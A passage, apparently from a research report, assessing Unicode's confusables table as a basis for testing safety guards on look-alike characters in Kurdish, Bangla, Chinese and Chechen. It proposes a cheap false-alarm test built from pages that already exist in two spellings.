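Only *SinoGlyphBench* both isolates visual changes and reports false alarms. The table has no safety tests for the languages whose speakers most need substitute letters, so the rate at which guards wrongly flag text in those languages is unknown.

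Unicode's table is also a poor basis for such tests in some scripts. It merges several forms of the Arabic letter heh and the Kurdish vowel ە into the Latin o, which erases a distinction necessary in Kurdish. ICANN, which coordinates domain names, has been developing separate rules for Arabic-script look-alikes.

The table does cover some real confusions in Bangla. The letter আ looks the same as অ followed by a vowel sign, and the table matches the two, although NFC leaves them distinct. Neither Bangla study tested this kind of substitution. The table also maps the Bangla digit ৪, which means 4, to 8 because the two look alike, so the table is unsuitable for rewriting Bangla text.

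For Chinese, the table has no general way to join 女子 back into 好, and it does not cover homophones. Restoring such text requires a model that uses context.

A useful and inexpensive first test for the neglected languages would use harmless pages that already exist in two spellings, such as Chechen with the digit 1 and with the palochka. Native speakers could collect these pages and run both versions through language identifiers and guards. Any difference in the results would be an error caused by spelling alone.
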